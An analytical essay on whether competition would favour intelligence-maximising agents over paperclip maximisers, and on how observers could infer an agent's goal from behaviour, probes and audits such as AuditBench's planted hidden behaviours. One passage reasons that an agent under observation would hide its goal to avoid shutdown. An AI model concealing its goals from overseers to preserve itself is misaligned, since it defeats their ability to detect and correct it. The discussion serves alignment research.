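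The Eudaimonians' disadvantage is that each of their probes must also carry instructions for what to do afterwards. But a probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge, so the instructions might add only a billionth to its data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass compared with its fuel, engines and factories. Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the probes by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than they might lose or gain through chance collisions. The probes could carry even less data if they were instructed only to obey later messages from home.

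Instructions to make paperclips, even with long rules about which paperclips count, should take no more space than instructions to make people happy. So if Shulman is right that the Eudaimonians can keep up, Clippy should be able to as well.

His conclusion depends on the universe being limited. In endless space, any difference in speed would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one. In our universe, the expansion of space puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach before such a tiny difference can matter.

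It also depends heavily on Shulman's estimate of the handicap. As a rough example, ignoring the expansion of space, suppose the agents start ten light-years apart and one is 1% slower. The faster agent would surround the slower one and confine it to a region about 1,000 light-years across. If the faster agent had to fly around its rival's territory instead of through it, that region could stretch for a few million light-years, still a tiny fraction of the billions of light-years within reach. With Shulman's handicap of a trillionth, the two would divide the accessible universe almost equally.

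Shulman was discussing work by the economist Robin Hanson on the race to colonise space. Hanson agreed in the comments that patient competitors could keep a large share of the unburned resources, but he thought this required a lot of foresight and self-control. A paperclip maximiser that was good at planning would have both. It loses almost nothing by waiting and has no other desires to tempt it.

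Copying errors could corrupt the goal over many generations of probes. Shulman replied that computers can resist mutation far better than animals can, because they can compare redundant copies and correct the differences. If each of three independent copies has a one in a million chance of an error in a particular bit, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. This method preserves the wording of the goal, but later probes could still interpret it differently.

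### When thinking more doesn't win

The most direct objection to the claim that intelligence wins is the success of ants. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their environments. Small digital agents could do even better by copying themselves quickly, using few resources, and stealing useful mechanisms from their competitors. Huge numbers of them might defeat a few very intelligent agents by being fast and varied. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but people have changed the environment of bacteria with antibiotics, and many bacteria have evolved resistance.

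Thinking also uses energy and matter that an agent could use to grow. Once the useful discoveries run out, an agent that thinks more than it needs to will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Selection therefore favours whatever amount of intelligence helps an agent grow fastest in its circumstances. This would keep a paperclip maximiser intelligent for as long as it had rivals, but it gives no special advantage to agents that want intelligence for its own sake.

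If competition favoured agents with nothing to postpone, the winners would be more like Shulman's Locusts. Carlsmith regards such agents as the hardest exception to strategy stealing. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip or intelligence maximiser that did the same would have no galaxy left to turn into paperclips or use for thinking. Shulman accepted that his Eudaimonians would burn some resources when they gained more than they lost by it. He expected the practice to die out as the universe filled up, because a small gain in speed is worth less when there are fewer places left to settle.

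The locusts' chances of winning also depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people have told him that defenders do. A commenter on his talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts might lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation.

If attackers have the advantage, an agent's best strategy depends on what it counts. A rival can melt down stored paperclips, so an agent that wants its paperclips to last must defend them indefinitely, but a finished calculation can't be taken away. When a reader asked about attacks, Shulman replied that the need for defence could spoil a plan to use energy slowly over trillions of years, but that a civilisation could still use it quickly for computation. An intelligence maximiser that counts total computation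 might therefore use its energy quickly, and so might a paperclip maximiser that counts every paperclip ever made. An agent that counts paperclip-years can't protect itself this way, because its paperclips must survive to keep adding to the total.

### If one agent wins outright

Selection works only while there are competitors. Suppose a paperclip maximiser invents a decisive weapon a month before anyone else and disarms all its rivals. It is then a singleton, an agent that no rival can challenge, so it no longer matters whether its goal would have been a handicap over the next million years. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to the argument, because an agent with a stupid goal would have to win only once.

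The author answers that ruling the universe is extremely difficult. The winner has to repair itself, police its descendants, watch for anything new and prepare for threats it can't fully foresee. All of this takes intelligence, so the pressure to be intelligent continues after the last rival has gone.

This is a good reason to expect a victorious paperclip maximiser to stay intelligent. It would probably spend more on guards and research than an agent that knew it was safe, and for a long time it might resemble an intelligence maximiser. But it can do all this to protect its paperclips. The pressure would change its goal only if some part of the agent stopped wanting paperclips, did better as a result, and escaped the agent's attempts to correct it. That is most likely in colonies too distant to supervise.

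The author adds that such a singleton would be contradictory, because it would be clever enough to conquer everything but too oblivious to notice that its goal was a by-product of training. But it could know where its goal came from and still want paperclips. The author also doubts that messy neural networks could hold a goal perfectly steady. This is more persuasive, but the goal of an intelligence maximiser built from such networks would also drift.

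A singleton could have any goal compatible with winning the early race, so its goal would depend on which agents existed then and which was ahead. Training and luck would influence that goal more than the long-run advantages of wanting intelligence.

### Dividing the universe

The two agents might prefer not to fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all matter. Each would then get 40% of the original matter on average, which is less than the 50% it would get from an equal split. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of contest from one with locusts, which like burning resources. A paperclip maximiser wants to use the resources, so it has reason to agree not to burn galaxies or build huge arsenals.

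The two agents could settle on an unequal split. An intelligence maximiser that already scores near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale might be almost fully satisfied with 1% of the matter. War would give it a 50% chance of losing everything, so it would accept 1% rather than fight. A paperclip maximiser with a linear utility function would accept any share above 40% and fight if offered less. If each knows what the other wants, the paperclip maximiser can demand nearly everything, unless the intelligence maximiser has visibly committed itself to refusing bad offers.

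They could also trade. Clippy could give up most of the dark matter within reach, which may be useful only as fuel, for a larger share of the iron. Both agents might then get more of what they want than if they split each resource equally.

Instead of dividing the territory, they could build a single successor to serve both goals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study how a machine should act for two principals, the parties whose interests it serves. They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. If the principals have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum

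w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect the deal between them.

A successor with these weights might still make only one product. Suppose a kilogram of iron can become either 1,000 paperclips or one unit of computation. If a unit of computation is worth 900 paperclips under the deal, the successor will turn all the iron into paperclips, and if a unit is worth 1,100, the successor will turn all the iron into computers. The successor would make both only if different materials suited different uses, or if the agents agreed on shares in advance.

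Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are no longer the best arrangement when the principals have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake.

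The robot can carry out this bet by updating the weights. It starts with a weight of 0.5 for each person and multiplies each weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half is worth 20.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects matter to last almost forever and the intelligence maximiser expects it to decay much sooner. Their successor would give more weight to paperclips as evidence for lasting matter grew, and more weight to intelligence as evidence for earlier decay grew. Both agents could accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and the policy they have chosen, which may be hard for two enemies to achieve.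 If they managed it, a single agent with two final goals would replace two agents with one each. But if one of the original agents kept making better predictions, the successor could end up working almost entirely for that agent's goal.

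## What an observer could tell about the agent's goal

Rivals can bargain or build a joint successor only if each knows the other's goal. Suppose a neighbour has watched a paperclip maximiser for a thousand years and seen it build only mines, power stations and laboratories. An intelligence maximiser would have built much the same things, so the neighbour may not know which of the two it is watching.

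Two agents can be distinguishable in three senses: by past behaviour, if they have already acted differently in the same circumstances; by future choices, if they would act differently in some situation that neither has faced yet; and by internal structure, if their code or circuits differ in a way that corresponds to their goals. Two people in a queue at a railway station may have behaved identically so far, although they have different tickets in their pockets and will board different trains. Similarly, Clippy and an intelligence maximiser could have behaved identically in the past but differ in their internal structure and future choices.

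This affects whether anyone could find out that a particular agent is a paperclip maximiser, but not whether such an agent is possible. It therefore also affects how much studying real systems could show about how likely such agents are.

### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the reward from the policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treated the size of this set as the main difficulty. The set always includes the function that gives zero for everything, because every policy earns the same reward under it.

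Suppose an agent builds a power station instead of standing idle. The station can later supply either ten paperclips or ten units of computation.

| Reward for a paperclip | Reward for a unit of computation | Advantage of building over standing idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building is an optimal choice in every row. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This criterion eliminates the last row but leaves the other three tied.

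An observer could learn more about the agent's goal by watching it in other environments. If the power station were useful only for making paperclips, Clippy would still build it and an intelligence maximiser would not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which such experiments could in principle identify a goal. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in every new environment, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

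### An agent that may plan badly

If the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans, even unlimited experiments may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. A machine that spends all its time making paperclips therefore has several explanations.

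| What the machine wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | It does whatever serves this goal best |
| As few paperclips as possible | It does whatever serves this goal worst |
| Nothing | It makes paperclips whatever it wants |
| To perform exactly the actions it performs | It takes the most rewarding action at each moment |

Choosing the simplest explanation of a machine's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner p and reward R. Any such program almost contains the policy already, since applying p to R gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into the explanation that the machine wants nothing, or that it wants to do exactly what it does, so these explanations are about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the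 planner and the reward also takes hardly any more code, so simplicity can't even settle whether the machine wants more paperclips or fewer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People can still judge one another's wishes, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions about planning that they did not get from observation alone.

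Clippy is an easier case than a human because its goal is short and it plans well. The true explanation of its behaviour would be roughly as simple as the absurd ones, and the modest assumption that successful agents don't plan backwards would rule out the explanation that it hates paperclips. The ambiguity matters less for predicting Clippy's actions, since explanations that imply the same policy in every situation predict the same actions. But someone who wants to help or repair the machine needs to know which explanation is true. If Clippy hated paperclips and made them only because it planned backwards, an engineer who corrected its planner would cause it to start melting them down.

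### Exchanging beliefs for values

Even a perfect planner's choices leave some ambiguity about its goal, because they depend on both its beliefs and its values. Taylor uses this in one of her arguments against strong orthogonality. Suppose Clippy thinks a nearby moon has a one in three chance of being rich in iron. A mine there would yield 12 paperclips if the moon is rich and none otherwise, while recycling scrap would yield three either way.

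A second agent doubles the weight on the moon being rich and halves the value of every paperclip made if it is. Doubling changes the weights from 1/3 and 2/3 to 2/3 and 2/3. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each becomes 1/2.

| | Clippy | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the moon is rich | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value of a paperclip if the moon is rich | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of a paperclip if the moon is poor | 1 | 1 |
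| Expected utility of the mine | 4 | 3 |
| Expected utility of recycling | 3 | 2.25 |

The second agent's expected utilities are all three-quarters of Clippy's, so the two agents rank every option in the same order. An observer couldn't tell them apart by offering bets. For example, if a bet would add two paperclips on a rich moon and remove one on a poor moon, Clippy would value it at 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, and the second agent would value it at 1/2 × 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0. New evidence about the moon wouldn't distinguish them either, because both agents would update their probabilities by the same rule and keep making the same choices.

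Taylor points out that one could describe all agents as having the same utility function but different beliefs about what produces utility. Clippy would then be an intelligence maximiser convinced that every paperclip contains a mind. She also notes that Yudkowsky's alien offer similarly replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief that aliens will pay for them.

She infers that if orthogonality fails for beliefs, it probably fails for values too, but she considers this argument weaker than her one from bounded rationality. It does seem weak, because redescribing an agent changes nothing inside it. Some descriptions are also much less plausible than others. For example, an intelligence maximiser that mistook paperclips for minds would have to keep making that mistake while learning everything else about minds.

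### The same record and different forecasts

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its next choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned exactly how often each one works, but the observer doesn't know what it believes about the causes. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a set level. The percentages in the table come from two models of the illness that Bellot and colleagues construct.

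| | Success so far | Success with the second drug, on one model | Success with the second drug, on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the past data, so the observer can't tell whether the AI will choose A or B for the new patients.

Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, let q be the share of past patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A if

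q × b > q × a + (1 − q)

In the example, q is 0.4, B always worked for these patients and A worked for half of them. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. If q were 0.9, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55, so the observer could rule out A.

Neither maximiser has faced the end of growth. With q at zero, the condition can never hold, however long the observer has watched. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows nothing about the agent's beliefs beyond what its record implies. An observer who can assume that a superintelligence has roughly correct beliefs about physics can predict more.

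### The last paperclip

An observer could tell the two maximisers apart if the agent had only enough material and energy left for one more paperclip or one more unit of computing power, and the computing power could not affect anything that happened afterwards. A paperclip maximiser would make the paperclip, while an intelligence maximiser that counts computing power would choose the computing power.

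Clippy would choose one paperclip over the computing power only if it believed that the computing power had no further use. If it saw even a 1% chance that the computing power would lead to 200 more paperclips, it would expect two paperclips from the computing power on average, and would prefer that to one.

A result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch helps explain why this choice is so informative. It concerns agents whose choices are partly random, so that the frequency of each choice shows how strongly the agent prefers it. An observer can resolve the ambiguity about such an agent's reward by watching it under two different discount factors (values of γ, the weight on later rewards), or in sufficiently different environments. In this simplified illustration, a computer chip is worth 8γ to Clippy, which values it only for its later uses, and 3.6 + 4γ to an intelligence maximiser, which also values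 it for its own sake.

| γ | Value of the chip to Clippy | Value of the chip to the intelligence maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

When γ is 0.9, both agents would give up the same amount for a chip. The last choice is like setting γ to zero, which removes the chip's instrumental value and leaves only its final value. An observer can't usually change an agent's discount factor, but a deadline the agent believes in could have a similar effect.

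If Clippy took the last paperclip over a unit of computing power, this would not prove that it wants only paperclips, because an agent with many goals might make the same choice. The observer could then offer a thousand units, then a million. Clippy would always refuse, but an agent that valued each extra unit equally, however slightly, would eventually accept. Since no observer can raise the offer forever, the test could show that any other goals are weak but not that they are absent.

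An agent may also take something useless out of habit, which an observer could mistake for a final goal of owning it. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in simple mazes where it had to reach a goal square. It always succeeded in mazes where it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of its attempts. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

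Choices like the last one are rare during growth, because almost everything the agents can acquire has a further use. If an observer starts with even odds between Clippy and an intelligence maximiser, a thousand decisions to build power stations leave the odds even, as long as both agents were equally likely to make each decision. Now suppose the agent must choose between two equally sunny plains, and Clippy would pick the one near iron 90% of the time while the intelligence maximiser would pick it 30% of the time. Seeing the agent pick that plain shifts the odds to three to one in Clippy's favour, so an observer learns more from a few near-ties like this than from all the decisions to build power stations.

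An agent that knows someone is watching may hide its goal during the test. Suppose Clippy's observers would shut it down if they discovered its goal, and it would then make a million fewer paperclips. It would turn down the one paperclip on offer whenever it thought that taking it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to shutdown. An intelligence maximiser that expected its observers to disapprove of its goal would have a similar reason to lie. The choice is informative only if the agent believes that nothing later depends on it, and if that belief is correct, the observer learns the answer too late to act on it.

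### Trying hard at a given task

Researchers have made more progress in measuring how hard a model pursues a goal that someone gives it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 17, and it actually reaches 16.5, then GD is 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

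To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In one part, the model had to find the height of a block from measurements that were typically off by about 10%, and it could take as many as it wanted. The models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Most of the models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the most capable agents of 2026.

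A high score also doesn't reveal a final goal. Clippy might build excellent towers to get more steel, and a model that only wanted to please its users might build equally good ones.

### Looking inside

If an agent's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is, an observer can examine its internals. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs that learn to predict facts about a model's situation from its internal activity. Their best probe identified about 70% of the squares in a maze correctly. On the largest mazes, its estimates of the goal's position were off by less than two squares on average. In the maze as the probe reconstructed it, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal. More than half of the model's mistakes in the real maze were correct moves in the reconstructed one, so many of them may have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue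 the goal.

Another probe was meant to read the model's plans. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the next five moves correctly at best about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

These results concern one model and a very simple task. The prompt showed the model where the goal was, so the probes may have found knowledge of the task rather than a desire to complete it. To establish that the internal map guides the model, researchers would have to alter the map and see the behaviour change accordingly. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity, its choices changed only if the replacement was made in all layers at once and at certain points in the text.

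In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is a definite goal to find. They ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also argue that different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether other programs could identify the task from a network's raw weights. The programs did no better than chance.

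The experiment is less damaging than it seems, because raw weights are an especially difficult place to look for a goal. Rearranging a network's units can change its list of weights completely without changing what it does. The argument about cheese is stronger, and it also applies to Clippy, whose past work may not show whether microscopic paperclips count. But in a room with yellow plastic and white cheese, the mouse would still act differently depending on whether it wanted cheese or something yellow. So some descriptions of a goal can be better than others, even if several are equally good.

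A more practical test is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether investigators can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Asking the models directly usually didn't reveal these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58% when it used the best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue.

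Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse overall than the best tools that used only prompts. They helped most with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, meant to steer models towards honesty, lowered success across all models to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator didn't use the tool enough or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. The planted behaviours were mostly habits and biases that appear in conversation, and a final goal that affects choices only after centuries of growth would be much harder to find this way.

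### Before the two agents diverge

How much an observer could know about the maximisers' goals before their behaviour diverges depends largely on how the maximisers came about. If someone built Clippy like the workshop machine, its code contains the rule that counts paperclips, and anyone who can read and understand the code can find that rule on the first day. They would still have to work out what the rule counts as a paperclip, including whether it counts simulated ones.

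Present methods could at most give an observer evidence of a trained agent's goal, not proof. Researchers train probes on examples with known answers, which Arghal and colleagues had because they had placed the goal squares themselves. A probe for final goals would need examples of agents whose final goals researchers already knew, and would have to work on an agent far more capable than those examples. Even a correct reading could become outdated, because the agent's goal could change when it learned new physics or met a stronger rival.

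The many-goal agent would probably be easier to recognise, because it might give up some of its growth to protect a friend who can offer nothing in return. To tell the two maximisers apart while they are growing, an observer could only examine their internals or watch how they choose between options that are almost equally good for growth. In the example where growth lasts 99 years out of 100, an observer who relied on the agent's main activity would get a clear answer only in the final year, when the agent already controlled nearly everything it would ever own.
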